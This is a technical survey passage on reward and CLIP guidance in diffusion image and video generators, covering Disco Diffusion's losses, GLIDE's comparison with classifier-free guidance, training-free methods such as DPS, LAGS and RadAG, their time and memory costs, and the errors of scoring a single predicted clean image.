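These programs used the public CLIP models, which OpenAI had trained on clean images. The sampler's intermediate states are noisy, so it matters which image the programs passed to CLIP. The code settles this for Disco Diffusion. htoyryla (2022), in *Basic disco diffusion with masks*, published a modified copy of version 5.4, and the computer-vision project OpenMMLab wrote its own port, *Source code for mmagic.models.editors.disco_diffusion.guider*. Both give CLIP a blend of the clean-image estimate and the noisy state:

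x_in = σ_t E[x_0 | x_t] + (1 − σ_t) x_t.

At the start of sampling, σ_t is close to 1, and CLIP receives almost only the clean-image estimate, which is still blurry. As the noise falls, the blend shifts toward x_t, which is nearly clean by then. The noise in x_t has standard deviation σ_t, so it enters the blend with standard deviation σ_t(1 − σ_t), which is at most 0.25 on a scale where pixel values run from −1 to 1. *CLIP Guided Diffusion*, a user's log of two runs with the caption "a red ball", describes the same gradual shift from the denoised image to the noisy one.

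The notebook's code passes the `clip_denoised` setting to the sampler and does not use it to change the blend of noisy and denoised images given to CLIP, although the help text describes the setting as a choice between the two.

The gradient passes from the blend to x_t both directly and through the denoiser. Backpropagating through the denoiser, a large network, at every step takes a lot of computation, so Crowson trained a smaller "secondary" denoiser used only to prepare images for CLIP. Disco Diffusion adopted it in November 2021.

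CLIP's score was only one of several losses. The weights below are the defaults in OpenMMLab's port:

| Loss | What it penalizes | Image it applies to | Default weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Squared angle between image and caption embeddings | Crops of the blend | 5,000 |
| Range | Pixel values outside −1 to 1 | Clean-image estimate | 150 |
| Total variation | Differences between neighboring pixels | Blend | 0 |
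| Saturation | Pixel values outside −1 to 1 | Blend | 0 |
| LPIPS | Visible difference from a starting image | Blend | 1,000, if the user supplies one |

Users could turn on the losses that had a weight of zero. The notebook's help text lists weights of 150 for total variation and 1,000 for CLIP, with a warning that its defaults are outdated. The reward is the negative of the losses' weighted sum. Most of it is unrelated to the prompt and serves to suppress damage such as speckle and extreme colors.

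For the noisiest 400 of the 1,000 noise levels, each batch held 12 views of the whole frame and 4 random crops. For the rest, it held 4 whole-frame views and 12 crops. This schedule matches the order in which sampling forms a picture, with the layout early and the details late. Each step used four batches, so each CLIP model processed 64 views to produce one gradient.

Finally, if the gradient's root-mean-square value exceeded 0.05, the program scaled the gradient down to bring that value to 0.05. Above that limit, a larger CLIP weight doesn't strengthen the guidance and only increases CLIP's influence relative to the other losses. The limit helps keep the sampler stable, but it also means that the weight no longer corresponds to the λ of the reward-tilted distribution. Disco Diffusion's users were tuning for pictures they liked, and no stated distribution describes what they sampled.

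### GLIDE's comparison

*GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, December 2021) compared CLIP guidance with classifier-free guidance on a much stronger generator. GLIDE's 3.5-billion-parameter denoiser takes the caption as input and produces 64×64 images, which a second diffusion model enlarges to 256×256. For CLIP guidance, Nichol and colleagues trained a new CLIP model on images noised to the levels GLIDE uses, as is done when training classifiers for guidance. The sampler then shifts each step as in classifier guidance, but replaces the classifier's gradient with the gradient of e_img(x_t) · e_txt(c), the dot product of CLIP's embeddings of the noisy image and the caption.

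In a separate test, Nichol and colleagues compared Crowson's notebook with a smaller noised CLIP trained only on the original CLIP's dataset, using ImageNet diffusion models for both. The noised CLIP produced images of equal or higher quality without crops or extra losses. They take this as a sign that training CLIP on noised images helps, and it probably does, but the set-ups also differed in other ways. The notebook guided a 256×256 model, while the noised CLIP guided a 64×64 model whose output GLIDE's upsampler then enlarged.

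The main comparison used captions from MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, and tested each kind of guidance at increasing strengths. Classifier-free guidance gave the better trade-off between precision and recall, and between FID and Inception Score, a related measure of quality. CLIP guidance gave the better trade-off between FID and CLIP score, and could raise the CLIP score much higher than classifier-free guidance could.

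If the CLIP score measured how well a picture matches its caption, human judges should also have preferred CLIP guidance on that point. Nichol and colleagues showed people pairs of images and asked which looked more photorealistic and which fitted the caption better, with 1,000 comparisons for each question. They report the results as Elo scores, in which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 percent of the time.

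| Guidance | Scale | Photorealism (Elo) | Caption match (Elo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (caption as input only) | – | −88.6 | −106.2 |
| Noised CLIP | 2.0 | −73.2 | 29.3 |
| Classifier-free | 3.0 | 82.7 | 110.9 |

The Elo scores imply that people would prefer classifier-free guidance to CLIP guidance about 71 percent of the time for realism and 62 percent for caption match. Each method used the guidance scale that judges had liked best in an earlier round, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain the gap. Classifier-free guidance also gave GLIDE its best FID on MS-COCO, 12.24 at a scale of 1.5, compared with about 28 for DALL-E.

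Nichol and colleagues suspect that CLIP guidance was finding adversarial examples, images that raise a network's score without a matching change in what people see. The CLIP model that computed the score was not the one that guided sampling, but the two could easily share flaws because they had the same training objective and half of the guiding model's training data came from the original CLIP's dataset. Human raters preferred classifier-free guidance even though CLIP guidance received higher CLIP scores, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. The score may also reward visible things that people care little about. CLIP guidance still beat unguided sampling on caption match about 69 percent of the time, but it barely improved realism, where it won 52 percent of the time.

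Crowson and colleagues found the reverse order when they rated the small GLIDE model that OpenAI had released to the public. It averaged 3.3 out of 5 with CLIP guidance and 2.3 with classifier-free guidance. Ratings on twelve prompts are weak evidence, but the difference has a plausible explanation. OpenAI had trained the public model on filtered data without pictures of people, and its base denoiser had only 300 million parameters, so CLIP had information about many subjects and styles that the model lacked. Nichol and colleagues saw a more worrying form of the same effect when they put the small model into Crowson's notebook with the original, unfiltered CLIP. The model then produced some recognizable facial expressions and hateful imagery, which the filtering was meant to prevent.

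### What replaced it

Text-conditional denoisers with classifier-free guidance soon replaced CLIP guidance. The case for CLIP guidance had been that it avoided the compute needed to train a text-conditional model. Crowson and colleagues calculated that the small GLIDE model, which took 9.7 seconds per image against 188 for VQGAN+CLIP, would have to generate about 384,000 images before its faster sampling made up for its training. But OpenAI had already trained the model and published the weights, so users only needed compute for sampling. In *clip-guided-diffusion*, a web version of Crowson's method, afiaka87 warns that results can be unstable and that some captions need their own loss weights, and recommends GLIDE-type models as "much faster and more reliable". Crowson also moved to classifier-free guidance, using it with jd_pressman to generate images from text in *clip-guided-diffusion-cfg*.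 The last update listed for *disco diffusion* is a fix from December 31, 2022.

CLIP's gradient then became optional. Hugging Face's *CLIP Guided Stable Diffusion using diffusers* adds it to a generator that already follows prompts, so that users can try guiding it with newer CLIP models. *CLIP-Guided Diffusion*, an online demo, runs the 2021 method with the stated aim of preserving it.

Researchers now use CLIP-type models mostly as rewards for testing guidance methods. In the 2026 experiments with the stitched value model, guidance with plain CLIP lowered the held-out score, while guidance with HPSv2, a CLIP model fine-tuned on human choices between images, raised it.

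## Passing the reward gradient through the predicted clean image

Disco Diffusion gave CLIP a mixture of the noisy state and the clean-image estimate. Most later methods give the reward model the clean-image estimate alone and differentiate the result with respect to the noisy state. This is training-free guidance. The reward model receives only images that roughly resemble the clean ones it was built for, so nobody has to train a noise-aware version of it. Write x̂_0 for the clean-image estimate that the denoiser gives. One guided step then runs as follows:

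1. Run the denoiser on x_t to predict the noise, ε_θ(x_t, t).
2. Compute x̂_0 = (x_t − σ_t ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √ᾱ_t.
3. If the model works on latents, turn x̂_0 into pixels with the decoder D.
4. Compute the reward r(D(x̂_0)).
5. Backpropagate from the reward to x_t, through the reward model, the decoder and the denoiser. The result is g_t = ∇r(D(x̂_0)), with the gradient taken with respect to x_t.
6. Take the ordinary step to x_{t−1} and add ζ_t g_t, where ζ_t is a step size.

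The ordinary step reuses the noise prediction from line 1, so only lines 3 to 5 add computation. In theory, λ and α_t determine the step size, although users tune it in practice. Adding λg_t to the score in the sampler of Ho and colleagues shifts the next state by λ(1 − α_t)/√α_t times g_t.

Ding, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Diffusion-based Reinforcement Learning with Critic Guidance*, apply the procedure to a diffusion model that outputs robot actions instead of images. For the reward, they use a critic, a network that estimates how much reward an action will lead to in the long run. The critic scores the predicted clean action, so it doesn't need training on noisy ones. They guide only the last few denoising steps, because at high noise the predicted action may be far from plausible, which makes the critic's gradient misleading.

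### Diffusion posterior sampling

Chung, Kim and colleagues (2022) introduced this form of guidance in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling for General Noisy Inverse Problems* (DPS). They wanted to recover an image x_0 from a measurement y = A(x_0) + noise, where A might blur the image or hide part of it. DPS requires only that A be differentiable, whereas most earlier diffusion methods for such problems assumed that A was linear and the measurement free of noise.

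If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ_y, the log-likelihood of the measurement for a clean image is, up to a constant,

log p(y | x_0) = −‖y − A(x_0)‖² / (2σ_y²).

Guidance needs p(y | x_t), which averages p(y | x_0) over every clean image that could lie behind x_t. DPS evaluates the likelihood at the clean-image estimate instead:

∇log p(y | x_t) ≈ −(1/(2σ_y²)) ∇‖y − A(x̂_0)‖².

DPS then drops the factor 1/(2σ_y²). It takes an ordinary step and subtracts ζ_t ∇‖y − A(x̂_0)‖², with ζ_t = ζ/‖y − A(x̂_0)‖ for some constant ζ. The gradient of a squared length is twice the length times the gradient of the length, so the length of the residual y − A(x̂_0) cancels, leaving 2ζ ∇‖y − A(x̂_0)‖. If two samples have the same Jacobians and their residuals point the same way but have lengths 10 and 0.1, the likelihood gradient would be a hundred times larger for the first, while the DPS correction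 is the same size for both. This prevents a huge residual early in sampling from throwing the sample off course. Because the formula no longer contains σ_y, a noisier measurement does not weaken the correction unless the user lowers ζ.

A log-likelihood is a reward with λ = 1, so another reward can replace it without any other change to the algorithm. Hwang and colleagues write the result as a shift of the ordinary step's mean by ζ_t ∇r(x̂_0). *RadAG* (Jeon and Kim, 2026) gives the version for flow models, where a step from t to t' becomes x_{t'} = x_t + (t' − t)v + ζ_t g_t. The normalization is harder to carry over. It divides by a residual, which is zero at a perfect match, but a preference score has no known best value from which to compute a residual.

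Training-free guidance replaces the exact guidance term with the plug-in estimate λ∇r(E[x_0 | x_t]). *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) explains that this moves the average inside the reward. *Efficient Weighted Sampling via Score-based Generative Models* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same formula by approximating exp(λ r) with a linear function around the predicted clean image, E[x_0 | x_t]. Deviations from this mean average to zero, so only the value at the predicted image remains. The plug-in estimate is biased where the linear approximation is poor.

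### What the denoiser Jacobian does

For a latent model the chain rule splits g_t into three factors:

g_t = (∂x̂_0/∂x_t)ᵀ (∂D/∂x̂_0)ᵀ ∇r.

Backpropagation works from right to left. The factor ∇r says how each pixel of the decoded image should change to raise the reward. The decoder factor converts this into a change of the clean latent, and the last factor, the denoiser Jacobian, converts that into a change of the noisy one. Differentiating line 2 of the algorithm gives

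∂x̂_0/∂x_t = (I − σ_t ∂ε_θ/∂x_t) / √ᾱ_t.

Backpropagation computes the product of this matrix with one vector without forming the full matrix. Stable Diffusion represents a 512×512 image by a latent of 16,384 numbers, so the full matrix would have 268 million entries.

The Jacobian has a statistical meaning. By Bayes' rule, log p(x_0 | x_t) equals log p(x_t | x_0) + log p(x_0) − log p_t(x_t). Differentiating with respect to x_t gives

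∇log p(x_0 | x_t) = −(x_t − √ᾱ_t x_0)/σ_t² − ∇log p_t(x_t).

Tweedie's formula says that ∇log p_t(x_t) = −(x_t − √ᾱ_t x̂_0)/σ_t². After substitution x_t cancels, leaving

∇log p(x_0 | x_t) = (√ᾱ_t/σ_t²)(x_0 − x̂_0).

Moving the noisy state a little in some direction therefore makes the clean images on that side of the average more likely. The average moves with them. It is the integral of x_0 p(x_0 | x_t), so its derivative is E[x_0 (∇log p(x_0 | x_t))ᵀ | x_t]. Inserting the previous line gives

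∂x̂_0/∂x_t = (√ᾱ_t/σ_t²) Cov[x_0 | x_t],

where Cov[x_0 | x_t] is the covariance matrix of the clean images that could lie behind x_t. The one-dimensional Gaussian example worked by hand earlier agrees. The clean value there has variance σ_t² given x_t, so the formula gives √ᾱ_t, which is the slope of the clean-image estimate √ᾱ_t x_t.

The plug-in estimate multiplies the reward's gradient by a covariance matrix, so it pushes the sample only in directions where the clean image is still uncertain. Suppose every clean sample lies on the horizontal axis of a plane and the reward is the vertical coordinate. The reward's gradient points straight up, but the variance in that direction is zero, so the push is zero too. The covariance also spreads the push to correlated features. If the portraits that could have produced x_t have either two bright eyes or two dark ones, rewarding only the left eye's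 brightness will brighten both eyes.

Timing matters for the same reason. Let a feature be either +1 or −1 in the clean image, with ᾱ_t = 1/2. While both values are equally likely, the variance is 1 and the Jacobian is 1.41. Once the model assigns 99 percent probability to one value, the variance has fallen to 0.04 and the Jacobian to 0.06, so the same reward gradient moves the sample about 25 times less. Guidance can therefore influence a feature much more easily while its value is still uncertain than it can reverse that value later.

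Near the end of sampling, the Jacobian is close to 1 in directions along which realistic images vary smoothly, because the remaining variance there is close to σ_t², and it is 0 in directions along which they do not vary. A perfect denoiser's Jacobian therefore keeps the part of the reward gradient that runs along the data manifold, the thin region of sample space where realistic images lie, and removes the rest.

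Shen and colleagues use the same covariance in a convergence guarantee. Under smoothness conditions common in optimization theory, one gradient step of a suitable size reduces the loss on the predicted clean image by at least a fraction proportional to the square of the covariance's smallest eigenvalue. That eigenvalue is the variance in the direction where the clean image is most certain. For images it is practically zero, so the guaranteed reduction is very small. In an example where a standard ImageNet classifier guided a diffusion model, the loss oscillated at high noise and then fell fast. The fall presumably came from the uncertain directions, which the bound leaves out because it depends only on the smallest eigenvalue.

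The identity assumes that the network returns the true average, but a trained network only approximates it. Its Jacobian may not even be symmetric, as a covariance must be. Classifier-free guidance at a high scale moves the prediction away from the average by design. Models distilled to run in very few steps are trained to produce a finished image early, so their predictions are not averages either. For such models, the covariance helps explain how the Jacobian behaves but does not describe it exactly.

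### Cheaper substitutes for the Jacobian

Backpropagating through the denoiser can significantly increase the time and memory needed for sampling, as *Gaussian is All You Need* (2024) points out for inverse problems. Several methods avoid or approximate this backpropagation.

ΠGDM, which Jiaming Song, Vahdat and colleagues published in 2023 as *Pseudoinverse-Guided Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems*, keeps the exact Jacobian and changes the vector that it multiplies. It applies to measurements that are linear in the image, so that A is a matrix. Writing J for the Jacobian, the two guidance terms are:

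- DPS, before normalization: Jᵀ Aᵀ (y − Ax̂_0) / σ_y²
- ΠGDM: Jᵀ Aᵀ (σ_y² I + r_t² AAᵀ)⁻¹ (y − Ax̂_0)

ΠGDM approximates the distribution of the clean image given x_t as a Gaussian with mean x̂_0 and covariance r_t² I. This adds r_t² AAᵀ to the measurement covariance, which weakens the guidance when the clean image is uncertain. In the one-dimensional example, the reward −(x − 1)² is, up to a constant, the log-likelihood of a measurement y = 1 with σ_y² = 1/2. Setting r_t² = σ_t² then gives the exact guidance term, including the denominator 1 + 2σ_t² that the plug-in estimate lacks.

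For images, the assumed covariance r_t² I ignores all correlations between pixels and gives every pixel the same uncertainty. If this assumption were true, the Jacobian would be a multiple of the identity matrix, and backpropagating through the denoiser would be unnecessary. ΠGDM still backpropagates through it, which restores the correlations its Gaussian leaves out but saves no time. Its formula also has no direct counterpart for a preference model, because such a model is far from linear.

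Two methods that Jeon and Kim describe replace the Jacobian with the identity. FlowChef does this for image models based on flow matching, and QGF does it for flow models that choose actions in reinforcement learning. Both compute the reward's gradient at the clean-image estimate and apply it directly to the noisy state. (MPGD also skips the denoiser's backward pass, and can use an autoencoder to keep the edited estimate realistic.) Replacing the Jacobian with the identity discards everything the covariance contributes. In the example of samples on a horizontal axis, the update pushes them straight off the axis. Later denoising steps can undo some of that, but fewer remain as sampling nears its end.

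REG, which Jeon and Kim also describe, lies between the two. It rescales each entry of the gradient using an approximate diagonal of the Jacobian, so it keeps differences in uncertainty between pixels but loses the correlations between them. It needs an extra backward pass, so the approximation does not reduce computation.

LAGS, the method of Kim and colleagues, estimates the product of the Jacobian and the reward gradient by a finite difference. Let g be the gradient of λr at x̂_0, let s be the score and let δ be a small number. Then

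Jg ≈ (1/√ᾱ_t) [ g + (σ_t²/δ) (s(x_t + δg) − s(x_t)) ].

The sampler moves x_t a small step δ along g, runs the denoiser again and measures the change in the score. This replaces the backward pass through the denoiser with one more forward pass, which needs no stored intermediate results. The gradient still has to pass back through the reward model and, for latent models, through the decoder. The approximation error grows in proportion to δ, but if δ is too small, the change in the score is lost to rounding. The method also computes Jg, whereas backpropagation computes Jᵀg. The two are equal if J is a true covariance, which is symmetric, but they can differ for a trained network.

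LAGS also weakens the guidance at high noise by multiplying it by ᾱ_t²/(ᾱ_t² + c(1 − ᾱ_t)²). With c = 10, the value used in all the experiments, the factor is 0.09 at ᾱ_t = 0.5 and 0.89 at ᾱ_t = 0.9. Performance was stable for c between about 0.1 and 20. Kim and colleagues derive the factor's general shape by minimizing an upper bound on the squared error of the guidance, assuming that the error is uncorrelated with the true guidance. Without that assumption, the best schedule switches guidance from off to fully on at some point.

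LAGS is modestly faster than DPS. On SDXL, it took 85 seconds per image, compared with about 101 for DPS and 32 without guidance. On the smaller Stable Diffusion, it was 6 percent faster than DPS. Kim and colleagues also report a speedup of 4.7 times over DAS, which runs several candidate samples at once. LAGS reached a higher PickScore than DPS on both models. The schedule is a more likely reason than the finite difference, which only approximates a gradient that DPS computes exactly.

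### Stopping the gradient at one attention block

Jeon and Kim's RadAG shortens the backward pass. Many recent generators are transformers, stacks of blocks that update each patch of the image using information from the others. Numbers called attention logits determine how much each patch affects every other patch. RadAG sends the reward's gradient back only as far as the logits of one late block.

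At each step the sampler runs the generator up to that block without storing what backpropagation would need. It stores it from there on, completes the prediction v, decodes the clean-image estimate and computes the reward. The backward pass then gives the gradient of the reward with respect to the block's logits. RadAG normalizes this gradient, moves the logits a distance α in the direction that lowers the reward, and reruns the last few blocks from their saved input. The result, v_adv, is a deliberately worse prediction, and the sampler moves away from it by using

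v + w(v − v_adv)

in place of v. Classifier-free guidance has the same form, with the unconditional prediction in place of v_adv.

Let q be the gradient of the reward with respect to the prediction v, and let K be the matrix of derivatives of v with respect to the logits. For small α, RadAG changes v by wα KKᵀq, apart from the normalization. It multiplies the reward gradient by KKᵀ, which describes the changes one block's attention can produce, whereas DPS multiplies it by the covariance of possible clean images. RadAG ignores how the clean-image estimate depends on x_t, so it does not approximate the plug-in estimate. It also has no stated target distribution.

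The attention gradient picks out sensible parts of the image. Jeon and Kim took patches lying on an object and measured how sensitive the reward was to each patch's attention. On average, 45 percent of the sensitivity fell on the same object, which covered 15 percent of the image.

The RadAG paper also proves that the update raises the reward of the predicted clean image when the guidance strength α is small enough. The experiments use α = 5 and α = 10, and one test suggests that the proof does not explain how the method behaves at these strengths. It compares RadAG with a variant that moves the logits in the direction that raises the reward and steers toward the resulting prediction. To first order in α, the variant has the same effect on the reward as RadAG. The two performed about equally well on the transformer FLUX.2-klein, but on SDXL the variant's PickScore was 22.9, against 24.6 for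 RadAG.

### Time and memory

Jeon and Kim timed DPS and RadAG stage by stage on FLUX.2-klein, which comes in versions with 4 and 9 billion parameters and makes an image in four steps. The images were 512×512 pixels, the reward was PickScore, and all runs used an RTX A6000 GPU.

| Seconds per image | DPS, 4B | RadAG, 4B | DPS, 9B | RadAG, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator, forward | 0.52 | 0.53 | 1.11 | 1.13 |
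| Rerun of the last blocks | – | 0.10 | – | 0.20 |
| Decoder and reward, forward | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Generator, backward | 1.13 | 0.19 | 2.36 | 0.37 |
| Decoder and reward, backward | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Other | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Total | 2.75 | 1.91 | 4.66 | 2.80 |

With DPS, the generator's backward pass takes 41 percent of the total time on the smaller model and 51 percent on the larger. It takes about twice as long as the forward pass, partly because of gradient checkpointing, which saves memory by discarding most intermediate results and recomputing them during the backward pass. RadAG makes the backward pass 6.1 times faster on the smaller model and 6.5 times faster on the larger, which cuts the total time by 30 and 40 percent.

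The position of the block affects both speed and reward. On the smaller model, stopping 13 blocks from the end took 2.45 seconds per image, and stopping 4 blocks from the end took 1.86 seconds. The later block also gave the higher PickScore.

The decoder and the reward model limit how much time any of these shortcuts can save. Together they take 36 percent of DPS's time on the smaller model and half of RadAG's. If the backward pass through the generator took no time, DPS would still take 1.62 seconds. Replacing the Jacobian with the identity would take roughly that long, and a finite difference would add one more forward pass, for about 2.14 seconds. RadAG falls between the two at 1.91 seconds. Jeon and Kim did not time either alternative, so their results show that RadAG is faster than full backpropagation, but not that it is faster than the other approximations.

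RadAG also doesn't save memory. For a batch of four images on the smaller model, it peaked at 35.8 GiB, compared with 35.1 GiB for DPS. With checkpointing, the peak probably comes from backpropagating through the decoder and reward model, which both methods have to do. SVDD-PM, which generates five candidates at each step and keeps the best without using gradients, needed 13.2 GiB but took 4.9 seconds per image. The stitched value network described earlier saves memory partly because it needs no decoder.

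The time RadAG saves over DPS depends on the architecture. On Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, a transformer that runs for 25 steps, RadAG took 7.5 seconds per image and DPS took 10.3. This comparison slightly favors RadAG because the model uses classifier-free guidance, as SDXL does, and RadAG backpropagates only through the conditional prediction, while DPS also backpropagates through the unconditional one. On SDXL the times were nearly the same, at 39.4 seconds for RadAG and 40.0 for DPS. SDXL is a U-Net, which shrinks the image representation to a coarse grid and then enlarges it again. RadAG acts on the middle block, so the gradient still has to pass through the entire enlarging half of the network.

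Few-step models keep the total computation low because every guided step requires a decoding, a reward evaluation and the backward passes. FLUX.2-klein takes 0.61 seconds per image without guidance and four and a half times as long with DPS, which is still under three seconds. The drawback is that the reward can influence the image at only four steps.

### Video

In video, the generator takes up nearly all of the time. Frame Guidance, a 2026 method by Jang, Ki and colleagues, controls chosen frames by backpropagating a reward on those frames through the whole generator. Jeon and Kim tested it on videos meant to loop, with the negative squared difference between the first and last frames as the reward. They used the 1.3-billion-parameter Wan2.1 generator to make clips of 81 frames at 480×832 pixels.

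Frame Guidance took 1,911 seconds per video, against 561 for RadAG and 374 without guidance. It spent 60 percent of its time on backward passes through the generator, whose transformer handles about 32,760 video patches at once, compared with 1,024 image patches in the FLUX.2-klein experiments. The backward pass through the decoder and reward took only 0.4 percent of the time, because Frame Guidance decodes just the frames that the reward needs.

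Much of this difference comes from the number of gradients rather than the length of the backward pass, since Frame Guidance computes up to seven gradients per step and RadAG computes one. Jeon and Kim also reduced Frame Guidance's step size from 3 to 1 because the default darkened the videos in their set-up. Over 100 prompts, the squared difference between the end frames fell from 0.0393 without guidance to 0.0049 with Frame Guidance and 0.0033 with RadAG. Both methods also reduced the average change between neighboring frames to just over 40 percent of its unguided value. The reward doesn't penalize this loss of motion, which makes a video easier to loop.

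## Errors from scoring a single predicted image

By scoring only the clean-image estimate x̂_0 = E[x_0 | x_t], training-free guidance puts

λ r(E[x_0 | x_t]) in place of log E[exp(λ r(x_0)) | x_t].

Scoring a single predicted image replaces the average of exp(λ r) over the possible clean images with its value at their average. The two generally differ, and the difference is called the Jensen gap. For an inverse problem, exp(λ r) is the likelihood of the measurement. *Decoupled Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems on Function Spaces* (2026) notes that the substitution is exact only if the likelihood is affine, meaning a constant plus a linear function of x_0. A likelihood is never negative, and an affine function that is never negative must be constant, so an informative reward generally leaves a gap unless x_t already determines the clean image.

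### What the gap depends on

Let C be the covariance of the clean images behind x_t, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the reward at x̂_0. If the clean images do not stray far from their mean, a second-order expansion gives

log E[exp(λ r(x_0)) | x_t] ≈ λ r(x̂_0) + (λ/2) tr(HC) + (λ²/2) ∇rᵀ C ∇r.

Training-free guidance keeps only the first term. The two terms it drops grow with the uncertainty C, so the error is largest early in sampling. They also grow with λ, so stronger guidance makes the approximation worse.

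Guidance uses only the gradient of this expression, and a large gap can have zero gradient. Suppose the reward is linear and the clean images behind x_t form a Gaussian whose covariance is the same for every x_t. The last term may be large, but it is constant, so the shortcut gives exactly the right gradient. A small gap can also have a large gradient. For example, adding 0.01 sin(1000x) to a function changes its value by at most 0.01 but its slope by up to 10. *Provable Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Bayesian Inversion* (2025) criticizes existing methods for approximating the likelihood and then relying on the gradient of the approximation's logarithm.

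This limits the value of the bound that Chung and colleagues prove in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling for General Noisy Inverse Problems*. For a measurement y = A(x_0) + noise, where the noise has standard deviation σ_y, *HybridLinker* (2025), a paper on generating molecules, restates it as

gap ≤ d/√(2πσ_y²) · exp(−1/(2σ_y²)) · ‖∇A‖ · m_1.

Here d is the dimension of x_0, ‖∇A‖ is the steepest slope of the measurement function, and m_1 is the average distance between x̂_0 and the clean images that could have produced x_t. The bound as stated fails for precise measurements. For example, if x_0 is +1 or −1 with equal probability given x_t, and a direct measurement with σ_y = 0.1 gives y = 1, the average likelihood is about 2. The likelihood at x̂_0 = 0 is practically zero, so the gap is also about 2, but the formula gives a bound of about 10⁻²¹. The exponential factor seems to be the mistake,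 because the steepest slope of a one-dimensional Gaussian density is 0.24/σ_y². Using that slope gives a bound of 24, which is valid but about twelve times the actual gap.

Even the corrected bound is loose when m_1 is large. If each of the 16,384 numbers in a Stable Diffusion latent varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.5, the typical distance from the mean, m_1, is about 64. The bound also uses the steepest slope of A anywhere, which for a neural network can be far steeper than any slope the sampler encounters.

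### When the average is not a realistic image

Suppose a model makes portraits that face left or right, and let x_0 be −1 for left and +1 for right. When both are equally likely, the predicted image x̂_0 is their average, 0, which looks like a double exposure of the two faces. Suppose also that the reward model gives real portraits a reward of 0 if they face left and 2 if they face right. If q is the probability of facing right, the exact log of the expected exponentiated reward is log(1 − q + q e²), which uses only the rewards of real portraits. Training-free guidance instead uses the reward of the double exposure.

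Two reward functions can agree on all real portraits and disagree about the double exposure. Both r(x) = 1 + x and r(x) = 1 − x + 2x³ equal 0 at −1 and 2 at +1. At q = 1/2, the exact quantity has slope 1.5 in q. The plug-in estimate has slope 2 with the linear reward and −2 with the cubic one, so guidance with the cubic reward pushes the portrait to the left. Training a reward model only on finished pictures does not rule this out. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Sample Reward Guidance for Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models*, likewise object that rewards are usually well defined only for finished samples.

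### Too much concentration within a mode

The shortcut can cause large errors even when the average is a good sample. Dandapanthula and Boffi show this for Gaussian data, where they can solve the guided sampler exactly. They study a plug-in estimate that averages exp(λ r) over k clean samples drawn from the true distribution given x_t. With k = 1, taking the logarithm of this average leaves λ r of one random sample.

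For Gaussian data with a quadratic reward, this one-sample estimate agrees on average with training-free guidance. Take the earlier example of N(0, 1) data and reward −(x − 1)². A random clean value behind x_t is x̂_0 + σ_t z, where z is standard Gaussian and x̂_0 = √ᾱ_t x_t. Differentiating its reward with z held fixed gives

−2λ√ᾱ_t (x̂_0 + σ_t z − 1).

Since z averages to zero, the mean of this gradient is −2λ√ᾱ_t (x̂_0 − 1), which is the gradient of λ r(x̂_0). Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that the randomness averages out as the sampler's steps become small, so the results below also apply to guidance through the clean-image estimate. For other data, the one-sample estimate averages to the gradient of λE[r(x_0) | x_t], where E[r(x_0) | x_t] is the function a regression network learns.

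Now let the data have mean μ and variance s, let the reward be −(x − a)², and write u = λs. With the memoryless noise schedule, the guided ODE produces a Gaussian:

| | Share of the distance from μ to a that the mean moves | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact guidance | 2u/(1 + 2u) | s/(1 + 2u) |
| One-sample plug-in | 2√u F(√u) | s e^(−2u) |

F is Dawson's function, F(z) = e^(−z²) ∫₀^z e^(y²) dy. With exact guidance, the mean approaches a but never passes it. With the plug-in estimate, the mean passes a once u exceeds about 0.85 and overshoots by as much as 28 percent near u = 2.25. The plug-in estimate also makes the variance shrink exponentially, while exact guidance shrinks it only in inverse proportion to 1 + 2u.

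In the running example, u = 1. The plug-in estimate gives a mean of 1.08 and a variance of 0.135, compared with the exact 2/3 and 1/3. This result depends on the sampler, because the closed forms describe the deterministic ODE. Solving the same problem for the random sampler of Ho and colleagues gives a mean of 1 − e⁻² and a variance of (1 − e⁻⁴)/4. The mean then stays below 1, though the samples are still too concentrated:

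| Sampler, λ = 1 | Mean | Variance | Average reward | KL divergence | Reward minus divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Exact guidance | 0.67 | 0.33 | −0.44 | 0.44 | −0.88 |
| Plug-in, ODE | 1.08 | 0.14 | −0.14 | 1.15 | −1.29 |
| Plug-in, random sampler | 0.86 | 0.25 | −0.26 | 0.70 | −0.96 |

With the ODE, the plug-in estimate produces 0.30 more reward than exact guidance and 0.71 more divergence. Dandapanthula and Boffi call this reward hacking. The reward in this example has no flaw to exploit, so the excess comes entirely from the approximation.

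The error comes from the missing denominator, 1 + 2λσ_t². With λ = 1, the guidance is three times as strong as it should be at the noisy end, twice as strong at ᾱ_t = 1/2, and correct only at the clean end.

Lowering λ does not fully fix this. With the ODE, λ = 0.44 gives the right mean but a variance of 0.41, and λ = 0.55 gives the right variance but a mean of 0.77. A user might accept these modest errors for a single Gaussian variable, but the problem is worse for images, which vary by different amounts in different directions. At λ = 1, guidance is almost right along a direction with variance 0.1, but the guided variance is nearly 60 times too small along a direction with variance 3, and no single λ corrects both.

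Xu and colleagues (2025) interpret DPS as maximizing the posterior rather than sampling from it. The Gaussian formulas partly support this interpretation. At λ = 3, the ODE leaves a variance of 0.002 where the exact answer is 0.14, so nearly every starting noise leads to about the same value, as it would with an optimizer. But the plug-in samples miss the most probable value under the exact target, which is 2/3 for λ = 1, and gather around 1.08 instead.

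### Damping the reward early

For Gaussian data with equal variance in all directions, the missing denominator is a single number at each noise level, so the sampler can put it back. Dandapanthula and Boffi replace λ with

λ_t = λ / (1 + 2λ v_t),

where v_t is the variance of the clean sample given x_t. In flow-matching notation, with t the share of noise, v_t = s t² / (t² + (1 − t)² s). In the running example, λ_t rises from 1/3 at the noisy end to 1 at the clean end, and the sampler then draws from the exact target. The correction takes no extra computation.

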